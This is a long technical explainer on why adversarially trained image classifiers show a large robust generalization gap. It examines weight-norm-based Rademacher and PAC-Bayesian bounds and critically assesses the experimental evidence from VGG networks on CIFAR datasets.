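# Weight norms in adversarially trained networks and the robust generalization gap

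## What the robust generalization gap is and how weights are measured

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, passes them through a stack of layers and outputs one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that is small when the correct class gets a high score and large when it does not.

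A network can do very well on new images and still fail on images altered on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed within a small fixed distance to raise the network's loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

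### Attack and defence as a min-max problem

The "fixed small distance" is the perturbation radius, written ε. Most work on images measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Each image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once.

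Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change within the radius that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization.

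Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the radius and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value raises the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from its original level. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps with α = 2 and ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale), so a value that starts at its original level can reach the limit in four steps.

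Adversarial training repeats two steps for each batch of training images. PGD computes adversarial examples against the current network, and the trainer then updates the weights to lower the loss on those examples. Each batch gets fresh examples because the earlier ones targeted weights that have since changed. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this update lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

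PGD may not find the worst possible change to an image, so the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the true worst-case error. The same CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. A comparison between training and test images therefore needs the same attack on both.

### The two gaps

Let $E_{\text{train}}(\varepsilon)$ be the share of training images that the network gets wrong after an attack of radius ε, and $E_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon)$ the same share for test images. With ε = 0 there is no attack and the images are clean. Then

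$$\text{standard generalization gap} = E_{\text{test}}(0) - E_{\text{train}}(0),$$
$$\text{robust generalization gap} = E_{\text{test}}(\varepsilon) - E_{\text{train}}(\varepsilon).$$

Take two networks with invented error rates, one trained on clean images only and one trained adversarially.

| | Clean training error | Clean test error | Attacked training error | Attacked test error | Standard gap | Robust gap |
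|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Adversarial training | 2% | 14% | 8% | 52% | 12 points | 44 points |

The robust gap alone doesn't measure how well a network withstands attack. The standard-trained network misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so its error is 100% on each and its gap is zero. The adversarially trained network has a much larger gap, although it classifies 48% of attacked test images correctly.

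A network can also have a gap of zero without failing on every image. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity, when trained against PGD, sometimes end up predicting the same class for every image. With ten equally common classes, such a network is wrong on 90% of both training and test images, whether attacked or clean, so both of its gaps are zero.

In these cases, as in general, the robust gap cannot exceed 100% minus the attacked training error. A gap of 44 points, for example, is possible only if the network classifies at least 44% of its attacked training images correctly. A robust gap therefore means little unless the attacked training error is reported with it. If two networks differ a lot in that error, it may fully explain the difference between their gaps. The gap that prompted the research came with a low attacked training error of about 4%. Yin, Ramchandran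 and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images.

### Three norms for one matrix

One proposed explanation for the gap is that adversarial training produces larger weights. A weight matrix may have millions of entries, so its size is measured with a norm, which reduces the matrix to a single number. Three norms are relevant here.

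The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the length of a vector. For the (1,∞) norm, add up the absolute values along each row and take the largest of the row sums. For the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

they come out as follows.

- Frobenius: $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16 + 25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$.
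- Spectral: the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The input (1, 1) attains this stretch: it has length √2, and W turns it into (3, 9), which has length √90.
- (1,∞): the row sums are 3 and 9, so the norm is 9.

The (1,∞) norm suits ℓ∞ attacks because it limits how far any output can move. If an attacker can move each input value by at most 0.1, the second output of W can move by at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is the norm times 0.1, and no other output can move further. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, define the norm by rows, as here, but Yin and colleagues define the same symbol by columns, which would give 7 for W instead of 9.

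How far can the norms disagree? Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, cite the standard inequality

$$\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{\min(\text{rows}, \text{columns})}} \;\le\; \|W\|_\sigma \;\le\; \|W\|_F,$$

where F marks the Frobenius norm and σ the spectral norm. For a 2×2 matrix that leaves a factor of 1.4 between the two. For a 512×512 matrix it leaves a factor of about 23, and across ten such layers the slack multiplies to about 35 trillion. Two networks can easily rank one way by one norm and the other way by another, so a claim that one has "larger weights" is incomplete until it names the norm.

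### The norm product and the margin

The usual summary of a network's weights is the norm product, the product of the weight norms of all layers. The norms are multiplied because each layer can stretch the change passed on by the layer before it. If the first layer can stretch a small change to the input by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 2, the two together can stretch it by a factor of at most 6, since the ReLU between them never increases a distance. With spectral norms, the norm product therefore limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by a given length.

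The norm product is a poor measure by itself because it can change without changing the network's predictions. Suppose the scores for an image of a cat are 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −2 for "ship". Doubling every weight in the last layer doubles the norm product and changes the scores to 8, 2 and −4. "Cat" still has the highest score. The top class also stays the same for every other input, attacked or clean, so no error rate changes and neither gap changes.

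The margin doubles along with it. For a single image the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score,

$$f(x)_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)_j,$$

so it is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. In the example it goes from 3 to 6. Had the norm product been 60, it would now be 120, and the norm-to-margin ratio would be 20 both times. The ratio ignores the rescaling, as any quantity must that hopes to account for a gap which ignores it too.

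Each training image has its own margin, and the margin γ of a network is a low percentile of these values, such as the fifth. If γ were the minimum instead, a single mislabelled image could determine it.

This algebra matters in practice because ordinary training inflates the weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 images. The product of spectral norms kept growing long after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Margins alone also failed to track generalization. When Bartlett and colleagues trained the network on randomly assigned labels, which teach it nothing that could carry over to new images, its margins looked much like those of the network trained on true labels. The random-label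 margins were clearly smaller only after they divided the margins by a complexity measure built on the norm product.

### What a generalization bound guarantees

A type of theorem called a generalization bound links weight norms to the gap. It gives an upper limit on a network's error on new data, given its error on the training data.

A test set gives an easy upper bound on a network's true error rate. The network was not trained on those images, so its errors on them are like independent draws, and by Hoeffding's inequality the error on 10,000 test images is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate, with 95% confidence. The same argument fails for the training set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis, explains that for any one network fixed in advance, only a few of the possible training samples would be badly misleading. But training chooses the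 network based on the sample, and may choose one whose error on that sample is far from its true error. The usual remedy is to prove that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, training error and true error are close for every network in a given class at once, so the guarantee covers whichever of them training produces.

The price of covering the whole class depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity measures that. Give each of the n training examples a random sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin. Search the class for the network whose losses line up best with the signs, high where the sign is plus and low where it is minus. Average the result over many rounds of coin tosses. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity with the worst-case loss within the perturbation radius, $\tilde{\ell}$, in place of the ordinary loss:

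$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,\tilde{\ell}(f(x_i), y_i)\Big].$$

For losses between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues state the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

$$\text{robust loss on new data} \;\le\; \text{robust loss on training data} + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

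With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 95% confidence the last term is under two percentage points. Nearly everything hangs on $\mathfrak{R}$.

A class with only one network has a complexity of zero, because there is no choice of network and the coin tosses average out. At the other extreme, a class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample can be wrong exactly where the sign is plus. That is half the time on average, so $\mathfrak{R}$ is 1/2. The guarantee is then that error on new data is at most the training error plus 100 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because error can never exceed 100%. On clean images, the class of all networks of a common architecture is close to this extreme, since such networks can fit arbitrary labels.

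Getting a smaller value requires restricting the class, for instance to networks whose weight norms stay below some cap, which is how norms enter the bound. The bound can still be uninformative. Ten layers with a norm of 3 each have a norm product of 59,049, and a bound containing such a factor can be far above 100% for every network anyone would train. A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly, with higher values for networks with larger gaps, but the theorem does not guarantee this because it only limits how large each gap can be.

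Even if adversarially trained networks have both larger norms and larger gaps, the norms may not cause the gaps. Farhang and colleagues warn that, for measures of this kind in general, even a strong correlation with generalization does not establish a cause. Fitting attacked images is harder than fitting clean ones, and this difficulty could increase the weights and the gap separately.

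## How weight norms enter the bound on the gap

The norm explanation depends on adversarial Rademacher complexity, $\mathfrak{R}$. With high probability, the robust gap is at most $2\mathfrak{R}$ plus a small term that shrinks as the training set grows. If larger norms raise $\mathfrak{R}$, the bound allows a larger gap.

The connection is simplest in a linear classifier, which has a single layer and no ReLU. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who may move each value by ε can lower the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so larger weights let the attack change the score more. For two classes, Yin and colleagues showed that if every allowed weight vector has length at most W, the attack adds at most $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{n}$ to the complexity, where d is the number of pixel values and n the number of training images. The complexity under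 attack is also always at least a fixed fraction of that term. The √d factor, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, disappears if the cap applies to the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length.

The gap is harder to bound for deep networks because the worst change to an image depends on every layer. The usual proofs for clean images go layer by layer and require the input to stay fixed.

### The bound for deep networks

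In 2026 Xiao and colleagues published a bound for deep networks with any number of classes. It uses a loss based on the margin: the loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of γ. With this loss, the guarantee for attacked error on new data keeps its form, except that the share of training images with an attacked margin of γ or less replaces the training loss. The attacked margin of an image is its margin after the worst change within the radius. If γ is the fifth percentile of the attacked margins, that share is 5%. The complexity then satisfies

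$$\mathfrak{R} \;\le\; \frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\max\{1,\, d^{\frac12-\frac1p}\}\;(B+\varepsilon)\;L_\rho^{\,l-1}\,\sqrt{\log(3l)\sum_{j=1}^{l}h_j h_{j-1}}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j .$$

The factors are as follows.

- $\prod M_j$ is the norm product. $M_j$ is a cap on the Frobenius norm of layer j, and the class contains every network that respects all the caps.
- γ is the margin. It sits in the denominator because a small γ makes the loss steep.
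- n is the number of training images. Four times as many halve the bound.
- B is the size of the largest clean training image, measured in the norm that limits the attack. B + ε is therefore the largest size an attacked image can have.
- $\max\{1, d^{1/2-1/p}\}$ converts the attack's norm, ℓp, into ordinary length. It is 1 for attacks limited by length (p = 2) and √d for ℓ∞ attacks.
- $L_\rho$ is the steepest slope of the function between layers. For the ReLU it is 1, so the factor drops out.
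- $\sum h_j h_{j-1}$ is the total number of weights in a fully connected network, since $h_j$ is the number of outputs of layer j and $h_0$ the number of inputs.
- l is the number of layers. Apart from its effect on the other factors, it enters only through a logarithm.
- 48 is a constant from the proof.

For two-class problems, Xiao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound with (1,∞) norms. It has no √d because the (1,∞) norm already measures how far an ℓ∞ attack can move an output.

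For trained networks, the bound is in the billions, so the norm explanation depends only on how the bound compares across networks. Other things equal, a network with a larger norm product relative to its margin has a larger bound.

### Where the norm product comes from

A class of networks has low complexity if a short list of them can approximate all the others, because the class then has few distinct patterns of loss that could match the coin tosses. The length of the list depends on how much an image's worst-case loss can change when the weights change slightly.

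Two networks' losses are simple to compare on a clean image because both networks receive the same input. Under attack, each network has its own worst-case version of the image, so Xiao and colleagues use one version for both. Suppose network A has a worst-case loss of 0.9 on some image and network B has a worst-case loss of 0.6. If B is given the altered image on which A's loss is 0.9, B's loss is at most 0.6, because no permitted change can produce a higher one. The two losses on this shared image differ by at least 0.3, the difference between the two worst cases. Any limit on how far the networks' losses can differ on a single input therefore also limits how far their worst-case losses can differ.

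Once the input is fixed, we can change A into B one layer at a time. For example, suppose both networks have three layers with norm caps of 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24, and receive the same image of length 1. Suppose also that the matrices of A and B differ in each layer by 1% of that layer's cap.

1. Replace A's first layer with B's. The matrices differ by at most 0.02, so the output of the layer moves by at most 0.02. The second and third layers can stretch that by 3 and then 4, so the scores move by at most 0.24.
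2. Replace the second layer. Its input has length at most 2 and the matrices differ by at most 0.03, so its output moves by at most 0.06. The third layer can stretch that to 0.24.
3. Replace the third layer. Its input has length at most 2 × 3 = 6 and the matrices differ by at most 0.04, which again gives 0.24.

Each swap changes the scores by at most the difference in one layer times the norms of all the other layers. A 1% difference in any layer moves the scores by up to 1% of the norm product, and the three swaps together move them by up to 0.72. If the image has length B + ε instead of 1, these bounds are multiplied by B + ε. The Frobenius norm works here because it is never smaller than the spectral norm.

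Each score moves by at most 0.72, so the margin, which is the difference between two scores, moves by at most 1.44, and the loss by at most 1.44/γ. If a network had ten times the norm product and the same margin, its loss could move ten times as far for the same 1% change in weights. The representative networks would then have to be ten times closer together, so the list of them would be longer. The bound also depends on the number of weights, because the list has to cover variation in every weight.

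A better proof could not remove the norm product entirely, because Xiao and colleagues construct a case in which the complexity of the scores under attack is at least a constant times $(B+\varepsilon)\prod M_j/\sqrt{n}$. Their network has no ReLU, and each layer after the first multiplies a single number by that layer's norm cap, so the network acts as a linear classifier whose weight vector can be as long as the norm product. Yin and colleagues had earlier proved a similar lower bound, with a factor of √d for ℓ∞ attacks, for networks with a cap on the product of spectral norms.

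These lower bounds apply to the class as a whole. A class with high caps on the weight norms contains networks whose outputs correlate strongly with random signs, but training on correctly labelled images may produce a very different network from the same class.

### The bound for clean images

To explain why the robust gap is so much larger than the standard gap of an ordinary network, Xiao and colleagues set their bound beside one for clean images, which Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved in 2018. As Xiao and colleagues restate it, that bound is a constant times

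$$\frac{B\sqrt{l}\,\prod_j M_j}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} .$$

They then split each bound into two parts. One part contains everything that does not depend on the outcome of training:

$$C_{\text{std}} = \frac{B\sqrt{l}}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad C_{\text{adv}} = \frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where h is the width of the widest layer, counting the input. The other part is the norm-to-margin ratio of the trained network, W_std after standard training and W_adv after adversarial training. Each combination of network and gap then has its own bound.

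| Network | Gap | Bound, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-trained | Standard | C_std × W_std |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | C_std × W_adv |
| Adversarially trained | Robust | C_adv × W_adv |

Xiao and colleagues treat the bounds as approximations of the gaps and conclude that the robust gap has two sources. They consider the increase from C_std to C_adv inherent in defending against attacks, but think better training methods might reduce W_adv.

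The part of this argument that concerns C_adv is weak. The ratio of C_adv to C_std is (1 + ε/B) · h√(log l), where h is the network's width and l is its number of layers. A 19-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 has a width of at least 3,072, because the input dimension counts toward the width, so the ratio is more than 5,000. When ε is zero, there is no attack and the two complexities are the same by definition, but the ratio of the formulas is still above 5,000. Almost all of the difference between C_adv and C_std therefore comes from the two methods of proof.

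Later work by some of the same researchers supports this reading. The 2026 paper first circulated as a preprint in 2022. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe its dependence on width as looser than that of the bounds for clean images. They prove a robust bound that depends on width only logarithmically. It matches an early version of the bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved for clean images in 2017, except that it uses the size of the attacked images instead of the clean ones.

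### Matching bounds and what they leave over

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, had already found matching bounds by another route. A PAC-Bayesian bound rests on how much random noise a network's weights can absorb. If a network keeps its margins when noise shifts all its weights, only the rough values of the weights matter, and the bound is low. Noise in one layer reaches the scores only after the later layers have stretched it, so a network with larger norms tolerates less noise. The resulting bound on the robust gap, up to a constant, is

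$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\; l^2 h \ln(lh)\;\Phi \;+\; \ln(l\,n/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}, \qquad \Phi = \prod_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|_\sigma^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_\sigma^2}.$$

As before, training images with an attacked margin of γ or less count as errors. The formula applies to attacks limited by length. For ℓ∞ attacks, the factor √d multiplies B + ε, as in the 2026 bound.

Φ is the spectral complexity of the network. Its first part is the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms. Its second part is the sum, over the layers, of the ratio of the squared Frobenius norm to the squared spectral norm. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the same bound holds with 1 added to every spectral norm.

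The corresponding bound for clean images, by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), is the same formula with B in place of B + ε. An earlier robust bound, by Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), assumed that the gradient of the loss never falls below some value κ near the data. It had an extra term proportional to ε/κ and to further products of norms, so it becomes infinite as κ approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues proved their bound without the assumption or the extra term. They concluded that the extra terms in earlier bounds are purely mathematical artefacts, although comparing the 2018 bound with the one for clean images might have suggested that its extra term explained the large robust gap.

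That leaves three quantities that can differ between a standard-trained network on clean images and an adversarially trained one on attacked images: the size of the inputs, the margin and the spectral complexity. Xiao and colleagues single out spectral complexity, writing in one place that it "possibly" contributes to the difference between the gaps and in another that it "likely" does.

Input size is a poor candidate for explaining the robust generalization gap, and weight norms are a better one, because an attack enlarges the input only slightly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum input size B is 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack radius ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore makes B + ε about 3% larger than B. The Euclidean length of an all-white CIFAR-10 image is 55.4, and the attack can add at most 1.7, which is also about 3%. A mid-grey image is half as long, so its length can grow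 by about 6%.

The bound contains the product of the layers' norms, so increases in each layer compound. VGG-19, an image classifier common in these experiments, has 19 layers of weights. If adversarial training made each layer's norm 10% larger, the product would grow by a factor of $1.1^{19} \approx 6.1$. At an unchanged margin, the bound would grow by the same factor. Because the bound is proportional to 1/√n, offsetting that growth would take about 37 times as many training images. An increase of only 0.16% in each layer's norm would match the 3% that comes from the attack itself.

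This makes weight norms a plausible cause of the difference between the two gaps. But the argument only rules out the other factors in the bounds, and something that appears in neither bound could explain the difference.

Larger norms could explain why adversarially trained networks have larger gaps than standard-trained ones, but not why a given network's robust gap is larger than its standard gap. An adversarially trained network has a single set of weights, so its norm product is the same on clean and attacked images. Yet its robust gap can be more than twice its standard gap, as it was in a network that Xiao and colleagues trained for the 2026 paper. Apart from the few per cent due to input size, only the margin, which an attack lowers, can account for this difference within the bounds. The table above doesn't show this because it uses the same W_adv for both gaps, although the bound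 for clean images should use clean margins.

### From a class of networks to a trained one

The 2026 theorem applies to a class of networks whose caps $M_j$ on the layer norms are fixed before the training images are drawn. The explanation needs a statement about a particular trained network and its norms, so Xiao and colleagues set each cap to the layer's norm after training and γ to the trained network's margin.

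The theorem's 95% confidence applies to a class chosen in advance, but here the training images have influenced the choice, so the theorem does not apply as stated. The standard solution is to list several classes beforehand, prove the bound for each, and divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. After training, one uses the smallest class on the list that contains the network.

For ReLU networks, a single list of caps on the norm-to-margin ratio can replace separate lists for each of 19 layers, which would produce an enormous number of combinations. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of another leaves every score unchanged, so only the product of the norms matters. Dividing the last layer by γ then makes the margin 1 and the norm product equal to the norm-to-margin ratio, without changing any prediction. The caps can be, for example, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for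 100 entries, which reaches beyond 10²⁹.

The repair loosens the bound only a little. Rounding the ratio up to the next entry at most doubles the complexity term. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, dividing the chance of failure by 100 raises the small term added to $2\mathfrak{R}$ from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Xiao, Sun and Luo use the same technique to prove their 2023 bound. They rescale the network until all layers have the same spectral norm, then run through a list of values for that norm.

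A cap fixed in advance limits the bound before training starts. If the cap instead follows the trained network, the size of the bound depends on the norm-to-margin ratio that training produces. The bound still describes the worst network with that ratio, which may generalize far worse than the trained one. None of these theorems predicts what ratio adversarial training will produce. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether W_adv is larger than W_std, and by how much.

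## The evidence that adversarial training produces larger norms

Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 88 networks to study weight norms and generalization gaps. All are VGG networks, which are image classifiers built as a plain stack of layers, in four depths: VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The number in each name is the number of layers with weights. Most of these layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image.

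Training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every small batch. The step size was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Most runs used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Xiao and colleagues had found this value best for accuracy under attack. Both kinds of training used the same optimizer and schedule, so these cannot explain a difference in norms.

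Adversarial training used PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The attack took 20 steps during training and 40 during testing. Twenty steps add up to 40/255, two and a half times the 16/255 width of the range permitted for each colour value.

Only eight pairs of the 88 networks allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of training. These pairs were trained on the full training set with the usual weight decay, one pair for each depth on CIFAR-10 and one for each depth on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The other networks had fewer training images or a different weight decay.

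### Norms and margins after training

The adversarially trained network had the larger product of Frobenius norms in all eight pairs. If the kind of training made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way, this would happen once in 256 tries. This is strong evidence that adversarial training increases the product of norms in VGG networks.

The size of the effect is less clear, because Xiao and colleagues publish most of the norm products as plots on logarithmic scales. On CIFAR-10 the products are roughly 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ for VGG-11 and 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ for VGG-19. A product of 10¹⁴ over 19 layers is an average norm of about 5.5 per layer. These ranges include networks from both standard and adversarial training, some trained on as few as 10,000 images, so their width does not measure the effect of adversarial training.

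One pair of exact values comes from runs that varied the weight decay of a VGG-16. The product of the layer norms reached 1.90 × 10¹² with standard training, and its lowest value after adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², 3.2 times as much. Over 16 layers, that is a difference of only about 7.5% per layer on average. The adversarially trained network had eight times the usual weight decay, which holds the norms down, so the ratio at the usual setting was probably larger.

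The (1,∞) norm, the largest row sum of absolute weights, gives the same ordering for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. The products are far higher, at around 10²¹ to 10²² for VGG-16 and 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for VGG-19, because of how the norm is defined. In the widest VGG layers, each output depends on 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights. If those weights are all of similar size, the sum of their absolute values is about 68 times the square root of the sum of their squares.

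The bounds contain the norm product divided by the margin, so they also depend on the margins. Xiao and colleagues used the fifth percentile of the margins over the training set. On CIFAR-10 these values lie between about 4 and 8.5 and are consistently larger for the standard-trained networks. The first and third percentiles give the same ordering. The largest value is only about twice the smallest, so where W_adv and W_std differ by much more than a factor of two, most of the difference must come from the norms. Xiao and colleagues also call the contribution of the margins modest.

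However, Xiao and colleagues measured the margins of standard-trained networks on clean images and those of adversarially trained networks on attacked images. An attack lowers the margin of any image, so the smaller margins may come partly from the attack and not just from the training. Measuring both on attacked images would not work, because the standard-trained networks misclassify every attacked image, which makes their margins and norm-to-margin ratios negative. Measuring both on clean images would be a fair comparison, but Xiao and colleagues did not include the clean margins of the adversarially trained networks.

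### Spectral norms and measurements by other groups

Neither of these norms is the spectral norm, which appears in the PAC-Bayesian bound that Xiao and colleagues proved in 2023. In the same paper, they state that adversarial training makes the spectral complexity Φ "significantly larger". They report values of the whole bound but not of Φ, so readers have to work out how much Φ grows.

For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 1.34 × 10⁹ for the standard-trained network on clean images and 5.97 × 10¹⁰, or 45 times as large, for the adversarially trained network on attacked images. The bound is proportional to √Φ, to the size of the inputs and to 1/γ. The attack enlarges the inputs by 3% to 6%. If the margins also differ by at most a factor of two, as in the 2026 experiment, √Φ must be about 20 times as large after adversarial training, which is an increase of about 17% per layer over 19 layers.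 The bound increases 2.4-fold on MNIST and 49-fold on CIFAR-100.

This result extends the finding to a third norm. It is hardly an independent replication, though, because the two papers share three authors and base their adversarial training on the same published code.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) provides an independent measurement. It examined whether large layer norms make a network easier to attack, not generalization gaps. Many researchers believed they do, since each layer can then amplify the attacker's change to the input more.

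Liang and Huang first needed a way to measure the norms of convolutional layers. Such a layer multiplies its input by a very large matrix in which the kernel's weights repeat, once for each position in the image. They proved that the matrix's largest row sum, the (1,∞) norm, can be computed directly from the kernel by adding the absolute values of all the weights that feed each output channel and taking the largest sum. For a layer with two input channels and 3×3 kernels whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1, each sum is 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, whatever the size of the image. They also derived a formula for the largest column sum, which is more complicated because it depends on how far the kernel moves at each step.

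They then compared standard-trained networks with networks from three adversarial training methods, and found that the layers of the robust networks had "comparable or even larger" norms. This surprised them, because if large norms made networks vulnerable, the robust networks should have had smaller ones. They had no stake in the norm explanation of the gap, so their agreement on the direction is stronger evidence than another result from the earlier team would be.

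"Comparable or even larger" is a weaker finding than a larger product in all eight pairs. Both can be true, because Liang and Huang looked at single layers. Layers whose norms differ by 5% look comparable, but over 19 layers a 5% difference multiplies to a factor of 2.5. Anyone testing the norm explanation on other networks therefore needs both the product of the layer norms and the margin.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained two networks with skip connections, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 12/255. They recorded the largest absolute kernel entry in each layer. They concluded that in both networks, the kernels of the first two layers amplify the attacker's change more as the training radius grows.

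The largest entry is a poor measure of amplification. An ℓ∞ attacker can move all nine inputs of a 3×3 kernel at once, so the maximum amplification is the sum of the absolute entries. A kernel with nine entries of 0.1 can pass on 0.9 of the attacker's change, while a kernel with one entry of 0.2 and eight zeros can pass on only 0.2 of it, although its largest entry is twice as big. The measurements therefore only weakly support the norm explanation, but they do raise the possibility that the growth is concentrated in a few early layers. If two layers alone produced a 20-fold increase in the norm product, each would need a norm about 4.5 times as large, and Liang and Huang's "comparable" would be an odd description of those layers.

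### The four gaps of one architecture

Larger weight norms matter here only if they help explain the generalization gaps. For this step of the argument, Xiao and colleagues train VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 once with standard training and once with adversarial training.

| | Standard-trained, clean images | Standard-trained, attacked images | Adversarially trained, clean images | Adversarially trained, attacked images |
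|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Test error | 10.45% | 100% | 26.34% | 58.92% |
| Gap | 10.45% | 0% | 26.34% | 58.90% |

The standard-trained network fails on every attacked image, so its robust gap is zero. In the other three cases the training error is close to zero, so differences in training error cannot explain the differences between the gaps. If the 0.02% was measured with the 20-step attack used in training and the 58.92% with the 40-step attack, the robust gap is slightly too large, since more steps can only find more errors.

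Xiao and colleagues then treat each gap as proportional to its bound, C times the norm-to-margin ratio W. With k as an unknown constant, this gives

$$k\,C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{std}} = 10.45\%, \qquad k\,C_{\text{std}}W_{\text{adv}} = 26.34\%, \qquad k\,C_{\text{adv}}W_{\text{adv}} = 58.90\%.$$

Only W changes between the first gap and the second, so the paper attributes that increase to the adversarially trained network's larger weights. Only C changes between the second gap and the third, and the paper attributes that increase to C_adv, which "scales with the perturbation intensity".

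Taken literally, the equations require W_adv to be 2.52 times W_std and C_adv to be 2.24 times C_std. The robust gap of the standard-trained network should then be 2.24 × 10.45%, or about 23%, but it is zero. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate, which is reasonable because a network that misclassifies every attacked training image cannot do worse on the test set.

But setting it aside leaves only three gaps, and the decomposition has three adjustable quantities: the overall scale, the ratio of the two Ws and the ratio of the two Cs. It would therefore fit any three gaps. If the adversarially trained network had shown a standard gap of 15% and a robust gap of 90%, the same reasoning would have attributed a little to the weights and a lot to C_adv. The numbers in the table can't test the decomposition by themselves. A test has to compare the two ratios the decomposition requires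 with the values that the norms, margins and formulas give.

### From 10.45% to 26.34%

The first increase requires a norm-to-margin ratio about 2.5 times as large. W_adv was larger than W_std in every pair, which is the right direction, but the 2023 measurements suggest that the increase is too large to match the gap. A 20-fold increase in the norm term would turn a gap of 10.45% into one of 209%, which is impossible. In the 2023 experiment, the bound rose 45-fold from the standard-trained network on clean images to the adversarially trained one on attacked images, while the gap rose less than sixfold, from 9.21% to 51.41%.

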